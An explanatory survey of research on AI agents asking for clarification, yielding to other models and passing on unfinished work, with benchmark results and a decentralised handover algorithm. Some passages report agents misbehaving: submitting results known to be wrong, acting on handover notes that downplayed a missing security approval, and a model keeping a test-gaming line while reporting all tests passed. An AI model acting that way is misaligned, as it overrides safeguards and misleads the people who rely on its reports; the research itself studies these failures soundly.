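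Most gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read the task text and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, and 61% when it had full access.

### Scoring too many questions and too few

A second language model plays the person who knows the answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, this model returns the stored answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer for only one.

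Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. In a task with five gaps, three agents might score as follows:

| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
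|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, of which 4 relevant | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 1, which is relevant | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 5, of which 4 relevant | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All three agents would still fail the task, because each leaves at least one gap open. Ask-F1 also uses a fixed balance between needless questions and missed gaps, whereas the α in YRC-Bench lets users choose how much to value an expert's time.

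### What the models did

The next table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with complete information and then with some information missing and the option to ask.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
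| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Part of the fall in solved tasks is due to the design, because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap open. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four in 14% of attempts and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. The fall in solved tasks therefore makes the lapses in judgment look worse than they are.

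The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly acted on wrong beliefs. For example, when GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship badges", it searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude often noticed that something was wrong but didn't act on it. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had explicit evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked. A language model sorted these failures into types, and the numbers are small.

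All four models found few gaps in the programming tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many programming conventions that they fill a gap with a common default, whereas an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that resolves a new gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the total, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of resolving a new gap is above about 15%. This threshold depends on the rewards the designers chose, and users who dislike interruptions might want a higher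 one.

On 30 new database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. On 30 new programming tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Training on one type of task also improved results on the other, though by less, so the model had learned more than the typical gaps in databases or code. However, every task in both sets contained gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when its instructions were complete.

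### Does asking improve with general capability?

Newer models do much better in the public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. GPT-5.3 Codex solves 4% of all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 32% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 38% and Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77%. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 80% in early December 2026. Some older models score higher in the ranking than in the original paper, where Opus 4.6 solved 24% overall, so progress is best measured within the ranking.

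These gains must partly reflect better asking, because no agent can reliably solve a task without filling the gaps in it. But the share of tasks solved doesn't penalize needless questions, so a model could also have improved by asking more questions in general. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, and the Qwen experiment suggests that such training would help.

Agents still do worse when they have to ask for missing information than when their instructions are complete. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon at over 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of fully specified programming tasks, but at 57% and 62% on HiL-Bench. Among the older models, too, general capability didn't determine how well a model asked. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at the database tasks when they had full information, but Gemini solved twice as many as GPT-5.4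 when they had to ask.

The instructions in HiL-Bench tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something. Recent models ask much less without such encouragement. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most omissions occur in tasks where the agent has to look something up. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that the models asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

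Asking didn't guarantee a good answer either. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. An agent can do worse by asking a user who doesn't know the answer, just as a novice can do worse by yielding to an unreliable expert.

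*SWE-Clar* (2026) had two models build new software for a simulated client. In one version, the agent read the client's materials, asked all its questions and then wrote the code. In the other, it could keep asking while it worked. Both models did better when they asked everything first. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only in the first version and on 7 only in the second, and for the other model the numbers were 29 and 3. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, Opus 4.6 missed most gaps until it started work. The results may differ because a client's requirements can be largely visible in the materials, whereas an undefined database term appears only when the agent looks for the matching column. Late answers also require the agent to revise code it has already written, which the models in *SWE-Clar* apparently did poorly.

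### When the other party has to act

In all these tests, the person only supplies information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) covers technical support, where the customer also has to do part of the work. If a customer's mobile data isn't working, the agent can switch on roaming in the phone company's database, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. As in DCL-PC, each party controls its own variables, but here neither can transfer them, so the agent has to talk the customer through each step on the phone.

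Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised, partially observable Markov decision process. Each party sees only part of the system, one acts or speaks at each turn, and both share a single reward. The researchers combined simple faults into 2,285 possible tasks and used 114 of them. GPT-4.1 played the customer and could operate a simulated phone. At the end of each task, a program checked whether the fault was gone.

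To measure the effect of divided control, a second version of the test let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 34% when it had to guide the customer, 18 percentage points lower than when it operated the phone, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. In a third version, the agent received the full list of necessary steps but still had to get the customer to carry out their part. Both models did better with the list than without it, so working out what was wrong was also difficult.

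The drop may overstate the effect of having to guide someone, because the agent that worked alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. The simulated customer also made an error that prevented a solution in 3 of the 50 conversations that Barres and colleagues checked. On tasks with more than seven steps, agents that had to guide a customer almost never succeeded, but working alone helped less than it did on shorter tasks. All the models date from 2025, and current ones may show a smaller drop.

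### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, but they also more often let it act without approving each step. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and intervening.

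By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. In sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns.

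Anthropic's data cover its users generally and come from late 2025 and early 2026. The data of Baumann and colleagues run until September 2026 and come from early adopters of one logging tool, whose maker's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions. The two studies may also define a question differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate their definition with Claude Code's tool for asking the user, and a count based on that tool would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

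Neither study can show whether the agent asked at the right moments, because nobody recorded when it lacked information that only the user had. Asking in 3% of turns would be ideal if the agent needed help in exactly those turns. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and an earlier question from the agent might have made some of these unnecessary. HiL-Bench's designers know what the agent needs to ask, but every task has at least three gaps, so the results can't show how often an agent would bother a user who had explained everything.

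Users and agents also control different things. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made most of the decisions on how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions on what to do. So an agent may rarely ask for help because the user has already settled the main questions.

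How often an agent stops also depends on the product around the model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a mode in which a separate classifier blocks risky actions. The classifier sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without asking anyone. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. The wording of the instructions can also matter. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study in which Claude Code never went beyond the user's request when its instructions included a sentence about obtaining the user's consent. When the researchers removed that sentence, Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of tests.

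## What is lost when one language model takes over another's task?

An agent that asks a question keeps its own plan and its memory of the work so far. If it yields, another model has to continue from files it didn't edit and decisions it didn't make. The rule for a single yield used a fixed 0.9 chance that the expert would succeed, whether the expert started the task or inherited it half done. Ganz and colleagues at Amazon Web Services measured how much difference inheriting a task makes for coding models.

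### Four ways to pass on unfinished work

They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each repair, and two pairs of models. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and the other was GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol. Some runs started with the weaker model and some with the stronger one. The receiver always got the files as the sender had left them, but the record of the sender's work (its reasoning, its commands and their output) reached the receiver in one of four forms:

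- the whole record;
- a summary by the sender;
- a summary by the receiver, which read the whole record first;
- no record, only a message that another agent had worked on the task.

Control passed from the first model to the second at one of seven points, between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the first model took on tasks of similar difficulty. For Haiku on a medium task, the switch came after 35 to 66 steps. There were 58,000 runs, including runs of each model alone.

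Ganz and colleagues summarise each kind of handover with two measures:

share of the quality gap recovered = (success with handover − weaker model's success) / (stronger model's success − weaker model's success)

share of the cost saving retained = (stronger model's cost − cost with handover) / (stronger model's cost − weaker model's cost)

Luna alone solved 58.7% of tasks and Sol alone solved 83.7%. When Luna yielded to Sol without passing on a record, the pair solved 79.7%, which recovered 21 points of the 25-point gap between the models, or 84%. A task cost $0.06 on average with Luna alone and $0.47 with Sol alone. When Luna wrote a summary, the average was $0.27, which kept $0.20 of the $0.41 saved by using Luna alone instead of Sol, or 49%.

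### From a weaker model to a stronger one

| What the stronger model receives | Claude pair: solved | Cost | Gap recovered | GPT pair: solved | Cost | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover, weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 0% | 58.7% | $0.06 | 0% |
| Whole record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 47% | 67.5% | $0.36 | 36% |
| Sender's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 60% | 68.8% | $0.27 | 40% |
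| Its own summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 49% | 68.8% | $0.43 | 40% |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 64% | 79.7% | $0.50 | 84% |
| Original task, after the weaker model's work is discarded | 79.2% | $0.90 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 100% |
| No handover, stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.47 | 100% |

Coding tools pass on the whole record by default. When the stronger model received it, that model closed less than half of the gap in both pairs. Dropping the record raised the success rate by 3.1 percentage points for the Claude pair (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 percentage points for the GPT pair (9.2 to 15.4).

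For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus was cheaper and better than letting Opus continue from the whole record. Even letting Haiku finish before restarting would have cost only $1.12. For the GPT pair, restarting solved more tasks but cost more. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by adding the cost of the discarded work to the results of separate runs by the stronger model.

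Passing on the whole record is expensive because every call includes the conversation so far. The stronger model therefore rereads the weaker one's work at every step, at its own higher price. After the handover, each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the whole record as with Haiku's summary. Haiku's record was also long, since it took 80 steps on a typical task when working alone, compared with 14 for Luna.

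Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model follows the weaker model's mistakes instead of looking at the problem afresh. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model restarts its own failed run. A written summary of the first attempt led the second to repeat the same faulty reasoning, so the method passes on the earlier edits without the summary.

The record explains only part of the loss, because a stronger model that received only the edited files still did worse than one that started afresh. For the Claude pair, inheriting everything lowered success by 10 points compared with a fresh start, and dropping the record recovered only 3.2 of those points. For the GPT pair, dropping it recovered 12.2 of 16.2 points. Most of the harm may therefore have come from the edits in Haiku's case, but it came from the record in Luna's. Telling Opus that a different model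 had done the earlier work raised success by about 1 point.

These figures cover only tasks the weaker model was still working on at the switch point, so they leave out the money saved on tasks it finished earlier. Each comparison included only about 24 hard tasks, too few to support the finding that escalation with a reduced record was cheaper than using Opus alone on those tasks. Each method ran only once per task.

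The benchmark is another weakness. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These problems affect comparisons between handovers less than they affect absolute scores. But if Opus has memorized some of the repairs, it needs Haiku's record less, which would make dropping the record or restarting look better than it is.

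*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on newer and harder tasks. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, the model Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% at $4.73 per task. When the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did the first 30% of its usual run and Kimi then took over with the whole record, the pair solved 47.8% at $7.77 per task. When Kimi instead received the record as a file it could search, they solved 62.0% at $4.45. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. It did at least as well after an early handover from Qwen as it did alone, though the handover saved little or no money.

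### From a stronger model to a weaker one

When the stronger model went first, its record helped the weaker model that took over. Haiku alone solved 54.6% of the tasks in this comparison. After taking over from Opus with the whole record, it solved 65.6%, and the cost per task rose only from $0.41 to $0.51. Without the record, it solved 60.9% at $0.59 per task. Luna solved 63.6% alone. After taking over from Sol, it solved 81.0% with the record and 75.4% without it. A weaker model without the record took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as one with a summary, probably because it had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

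The switch points in this study were fixed in advance, so control could change just before an important discovery or long after it. Li and colleagues looked at what happened between an unsuccessful handover and a later, successful one. Before the successful handover, the stronger model had usually produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed the remaining problem. In one case, the stronger model's compression program still failed, but it had traced the fault to one part of the encoder, and Qwen could then write a correct version.

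Li and colleagues first told the stronger models to yield when they noticed these signs. Kimi K3 never yielded in 113 tasks, and GLM-5.3 yielded in 6. GPT-5.6 Sol yielded every time, but this reduced the cost only from $5.32 to $3.75 per task. They then trained a small separate model, AgentBaton, on 4,000 recorded runs in which the coding agent Codex had marked the earliest suitable moment to yield.

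Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, AgentBaton cut costs by 66% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy changed by less than 5% in relative terms. With Kimi K3 and Qwen on DeepSWE, AgentBaton reached 72.6% accuracy at $1.28 per task, compared with 69.9% when the switch came after a fixed number of turns and 29.2% for Qwen alone. The savings are somewhat overstated where Qwen took over, because Li and colleagues counted its computation as free.

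### The yield rule after a handover

These results change what the one-step rule should compare. Suppose again that a task is worth 10 and calling the expert subtracts 2 from that value, with the success rates of the GPT pair.

| Expert's situation | Expert's chance | Gain over letting Luna continue | Should Luna yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the task itself | 83.7% | 2.50 | Yes |
| Inherits the whole record | 67.5% | 0.88 | No |
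| Inherits only the files | 79.7% | 2.10 | Yes, barely |

A rule that uses the expert's score on tasks it starts itself would tell Luna to yield and pass on everything, which would lose 1.12 on average. What the expert receives has to be part of the decision. If *p* is the novice's chance of success if it carries on, *qᵢ* the expert's chance if it receives the work in form *i*, and *cᵢ* the cost of that handover, the novice should yield when, for some form *i*,

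10 × (*qᵢ* − *p*) > *cᵢ*

and use the form with the largest difference between the two sides. Discarding the work and restarting is one of the forms. The rule also allows for yielding to a weaker agent, because Qwen's chance after Kimi's preparation was far better than its chance from the start.

How much the expert can recover also depends on when it takes over. With the whole record, Opus recovered an average of 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four latest.

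The expert's chance of success also depends on which model acted before it. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every ordered pair of nine models on conversations in which a user adds instructions over three turns. One model wrote the first two replies and the other wrote the last. GPT-5 nano scored 13 points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 8 points lower after GPT-5 nano's replies than after its own. The score also reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions, which explains some of these differences.

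Measuring *q* for every ordered pair of nine models takes 72 separate measurements, but there may be a shortcut. Khraishi and colleagues explained 70% to 74% of the variation with only 18 numbers, two for each model. One is the model's average effect as a sender, and the other is how it responds to other models' work.

### When the record is worth passing on

Dropping the record is a poor general policy. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model on 75 coding tasks and had Qwen, Gemma or Devstral models of roughly similar size take over. With only the files, the receivers solved 34% to 46% of the resulting cases. With the whole record, they solved 49% to 53% and needed less than half as many actions and observations. Summaries and structured notes also saved work, but clearly raised the success rate only for Devstral. These results fit those of Ganz and colleagues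 if the value of the record depends on whether the receiver could easily have reasoned better than the sender. Opus could reason better than Haiku, but these receivers had no such advantage over the Qwen model they replaced.

The loss also depends on the kind of task. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user reveals requirements bit by bit. A stronger Claude model that took over with the whole record recovered 86% of the gap, and a weaker one only 31%, since only the last model to act sees the complete request. In web searches by the GPT pair, the stronger model recovered 96%, perhaps because the facts a weaker model finds are still correct, but taking over cost more than restarting.

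Some parts of a record also hold decisions that are preserved nowhere else, such as a user's choice of plan. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six receiving models either the end of a transcript or an organised list, of the same length, of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The models met every requirement on 28–45% of tasks with the end of the transcript, 37–52% with the list and 42–58% with the full history. These synthetic tasks tested whether a model respected what was already settled, so the history contained fewer dead ends than the history of a failed repair would.

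The record can also be useful in deciding whether to hand over a task, even if the receiver never sees it. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a bug for three turns, and a trained model uses the record to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. If success seems unlikely, a stronger model starts again from the original request so that it doesn't inherit the cheap model's mistakes.

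### When restarting is not an option

A restart is attractive only if it brings in a better model and leaves enough budget for a new attempt. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested restarts with the same model, counting all attempts at a task towards one token limit. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, uninterrupted runs solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% under a typical learned restart rule. Across several settings and limits, only one of 224 restart configurations solved more tasks than uninterrupted runs, and by a negligible margin.

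Restarting can also do damage. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but has not yet sent the receipt. If the next agent starts over, it pays the invoice again, and if it assumes the job is done, nobody sends the receipt.

In one method, a program first lists what is settled and what remains to be done. The receiving model then proposes a complete plan, and the program checks that it covers every open item and repeats nothing. An item counts as done only when the real system confirms it. When GPT-5.4 mini yielded to GPT-5.5, average accuracy across five environments was 70.8%, at about a third of the cost of GPT-5.5 alone, which scored 69.6%. However, the list can be incomplete. An audit found that it captured 62 of 68 outstanding changes, and a plan can pass the check without covering the missing items.

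### When a requirement becomes a remark

A model that takes over a task can know every fact and still miss that one of them forbids an action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but security approval is missing. A reviewing model with access to all the rules notices the missing approval. A second model call writes a handover note, and a third chooses the action without seeing the full rules. In all 1,296 main runs, the reviewer had correctly identified the condition that blocked the action.

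| How the writer produced the note | Block weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the block directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised, but kept a fixed set of fields | 28% | 0% |
| Fitted the block into an existing plan | 65% | 29% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76% | 33% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 77% | 61% |
| Summarised several times in a row | 97% | 32% |

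In the vendor case, the note still mentioned the approval requirement but described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last model acknowledged that approval was missing and sent the summary anyway.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handovers fail, because Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the block. They also told the acting model to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding, which made a weakened note more dangerous. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while a DeepSeek model chose one in 58% of runs.

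One test of what restores a block added four pieces of information to 64 notes, most of them damaged: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a related test with newly written notes, adding only the label that marks the action as blocked reduced the rate from 81% to zero, whereas adding only the missing requirement left it at 73%. Stating that approval was missing had little effect unless the note also made clear that the action had to wait.

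Telling the acting model to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But this left the notes damaged, so any later agent that relied on them without the same instruction would risk taking forbidden actions.

Inherited work can conceal that a rule was broken, as well as that a rule is missing. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. Leading models handled 81% of these takeovers correctly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Of their 56 failures on coding tasks, 44 left the cheat in the final code. In one, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over and recognised that the test was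 wrong, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

Showing the receiving model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped it undo cheating in altered test files much more than in code written to satisfy a faulty test. Altered test files survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, while code written to satisfy a faulty test survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. A list of changes makes an altered test easy to spot and restore, but to remove code that satisfies a faulty test, the model has to leave that test failing.

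## How can agents learn to pass on work when none of them sees the whole task?

Ganz and colleagues could measure the drawbacks of each kind of handover because they had the records of both models and could test the finished repair. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with that access. Suppose one company runs a coding agent, another a testing agent and a third a reviewing agent, and the agents pass a repair among themselves. If each company keeps its agent's prompts and reasoning private, nobody can collect complete runs and compare them.

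In *Learning to Hand Off*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled tasks that no single agent sees in full and developed a method for each agent to learn where to send the work next. Each agent learns its own part of the coordination policy, whereas UCRL2-MC uses a single switching policy that sees the state of the task and chooses among all the agents. A party that can see the whole task can use a central coordinator or combine one with local decisions. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that some mixture was more accurate than either fully central or fully local control in five of six settings, though they tried 13 mixtures, which gave the mixtures more chances to come out ahead.

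### One active agent and one shared artifact

Li and colleagues call their model an interface-constrained semi-Markov decision process. Exactly one agent is active at each step. It works on an artifact, such as a file or a conversation, which is the only thing that passes between agents. Each agent also keeps a private state, such as its notes, between its turns. No agent observes the true state of the task, such as where a bug is.

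An agent may base its decisions on only part of the artifact. In one experiment, the agents reduce a long discussion to four yes-or-no facts and use only those to decide who should act next.

The active agent chooses an action and a successor. It keeps control if it names itself and yields if it names another agent, and it can also end the task. An inactive agent can't request control in this model, so a tester with a better test has to wait until another agent gives it control.

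### Counting time in handovers

A coding agent may yield control after one step or after twenty. Nobody else decides anything during its turn, so Li and colleagues treat each handover, rather than each step, as a decision point. The time between decisions is therefore random, whereas each action in an ordinary Markov decision process takes exactly one step.

A semi-Markov decision process allows for turns of different lengths. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives the equation for a policy's value in such a process. It differs from the equation for an ordinary Markov decision process mainly by raising the discount factor to the power of the number of steps taken. With a discount factor of 0.9, a later value of 10 counts as 9 after a turn of one step, 7.29 after three steps and 3.49 after ten. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)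 also discounts rewards within a turn, so three successive rewards of 1 are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the start of the turn.

A slow agent therefore has to achieve more than a fast one to be worth choosing. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a quick tester that takes one step and leaves the repair in a state worth 5 has a value of 4.5. A thorough tester that takes five steps and leaves it in a state worth 6 has a value of only 3.54.

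The learning method uses the actual length of each turn to calculate the discount, because the average length can give the wrong value. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a turn that is equally likely to last one step or five has an average discount of 0.745, but the discount for the average length of three steps is 0.729.

### What the successor sends back

For every situation it can observe, each agent estimates the value of handing over to each possible successor. But that value depends on what happens next, and the agent can't see what its successor sees. Under IC-Q, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, the successor does this part of the calculation:

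1. The active agent works until it picks a successor. It usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.
2. The successor looks at the artifact and finds the highest of its own estimates for that situation.
3. It sends this number back to its predecessor.
4. The predecessor moves its estimate towards a target, which is the reward from its own turn plus the discounted number from the successor.

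Suppose the coding agent's turn lasts three steps and earns a reward of 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the tester sends back 5. The target is

2 + 0.9³ × 5 = 2 + 0.729 × 5 = 5.645.

Discounting only once, as if the turn had lasted one step, would give a target of 6.5, which is too high.

Li and colleagues describe the communication at each handover as exactly one number. In their algorithm, however, the successor sends the predecessor three numbers: the successor's value, the length of the turn the predecessor has just finished, and the reward accumulated during that turn. A predecessor that can count its own steps and observe its own reward would need only the first. In either case, the message is short and contains no reasoning or prompts.

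These messages pass information about the reward back to earlier agents. Suppose the coder hands over to the tester, the tester to the reviewer, and the reviewer ends the task with a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero and each turn lasts one step. After the first run, only the reviewer's estimate has changed. In the second run the reviewer sends a positive value to the tester, and in the third the tester sends one to the coder. With enough repetition, the reviewer's estimate approaches 10, the tester's 9 and the coder's 8.1.

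### An older version in computer networks

Boyan and Littman's *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1993) used the same kind of message to send data through a network. In their algorithm, Q-routing, a node forwards a packet to a neighbour, which immediately returns its estimate of the remaining delivery time. The sender adds the time the packet spent waiting and travelling, and uses the total to update its own estimate.

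In a simulated network of 36 nodes, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing when traffic was light. In heavy traffic it did much better, because it learned to send some packets on longer routes around the crowded centre.

Q-routing updates only the estimate for the neighbour it has chosen. If a node's estimate of the delivery time along the best route is too high, it may never use that route and so never correct the estimate. Boyan and Littman tried having each node request estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. This removed the problem in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the nodes kept switching between two bottlenecks and deliveries became slower than with the basic method. IC-Q instead tries random successors, but a trial can send real work to the wrong agent.

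Another weakness, described in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025), is that two nodes can each base their estimate on the other's, so an error can circulate between them. Discounting limits this in IC-Q because an error shrinks each time it passes from one agent to another.

IC-Q follows a single artifact, so it doesn't model queues. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, handle many tasks at once with a simple score for forwarding a task to a neighbour:

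own backlog − neighbour's backlog + *V* × (neighbour's success rate − own success rate)

*V* sets how much skill counts relative to waiting. Suppose an agent has a backlog of 6 and a success rate of 0.5, and the next agent has a backlog of 4 and a success rate of 0.8. With *V* = 10, the score is (6 − 4) + 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 5, and the agent forwards the task if this exceeds a set margin. The system was more accurate on average than the methods it was compared with and completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks in the same time. But the score reflects only the next agent, whereas IC-Q's values reflect everything that follows.

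### Three sources of error

Earlier decentralised systems, such as *AgentNet* (2025), adjust the links between agents by hand-designed rules, without a guarantee that the agents will learn good handovers. For IC-Q, Li and colleagues proved a limit on the average squared difference between the agents' estimates and the best values achievable with the full artifact. The limit has three parts:

- **Approximation.** Each agent stores its estimates in a neural network, which may not be able to represent the right values exactly. A wider network reduces this error.
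- **Information lost at the interface.** Two artifacts may look the same to an agent but need different successors. More data doesn't help, because the agent still can't tell them apart.
- **Insufficient mixing.** Each situation grows out of the previous one, so a short stretch of experience may cover only a few kinds of situation. This error shrinks as the agents gain experience, but slowly if situations take a long time to change.

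The loss at the interface can build up over many handovers. Suppose an agent's limited view makes its estimate of each turn's reward wrong by up to 0.1, but doesn't affect its predictions of what comes next. In the proof, the resulting error in long-run value is at most 0.1 / (1 − average discount). If every turn lasts one step and the discount factor is 0.9, this bound is 1.0, ten times the maximum error for a single turn. If every turn lasts three steps, the bound is 0.37. But longer turns don't necessarily help, because the reward from a long turn may be harder to predict.

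The third part shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the amount of data. If the mixing time stays the same, increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 handovers reduces this part to about 13% of its former size.

The limit applies to an average weighted by how often each situation occurs, so it allows large errors in rare situations. An error of 5 in a situation that comes up 1% of the time adds only 0.25 to the average squared error, even if that situation is a security flaw that the coder should have passed to a specialist.

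The proof also assumes that the networks stay close to their starting point, where they behave almost linearly, and that the updates still converge when the discount is random. Its constants depend on properties of the task that designers rarely know, so the result is more useful for deciding what to improve than for calculating how many runs are needed.

### Four experiments

The first experiment tested the theory in an artificial task with 10 agents and 50 possible artifacts. Li and colleagues hid more and more of the artifact, until the agents could distinguish only three groups. The measured loss of information correlated with the resulting loss of value at 0.92. More data reduced the error, but the error levelled off at a higher value when the agents saw less of the artifact. These results support the division into three parts, though a correlation doesn't show how close the limit is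 to the actual error.

In the second experiment, four copies of GPT-4o-mini solved multiple-choice mathematics problems. A commissioner opened and closed the discussion, a thinker reasoned step by step, a checker looked for mistakes and an editor wrote the answer. To choose a successor, they considered only whether there was an answer and whether someone had changed it, checked it and judged it correct. The baselines included a direct answer and four fixed workflows, two of which appear here:

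| Problems | Direct answer | Reasoning without a check | Reasoning with a check | Learned by IC-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 29.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| MMLU, high school | 41.5% | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| MMLU, elementary | 64.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

IC-Q settled on the best fixed workflow each time, using the checker for the harder problems and leaving it out for the elementary ones, where it introduced errors. However, IC-Q found nothing better than the workflows people had already designed, and it gained at most 1.8 percentage points over always reasoning without a check. The learning problem was also small. Four yes-or-no facts make 16 situations, and with five options in each, an agent has at most 80 values to learn. A simple table could hold them, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from richer artifacts.

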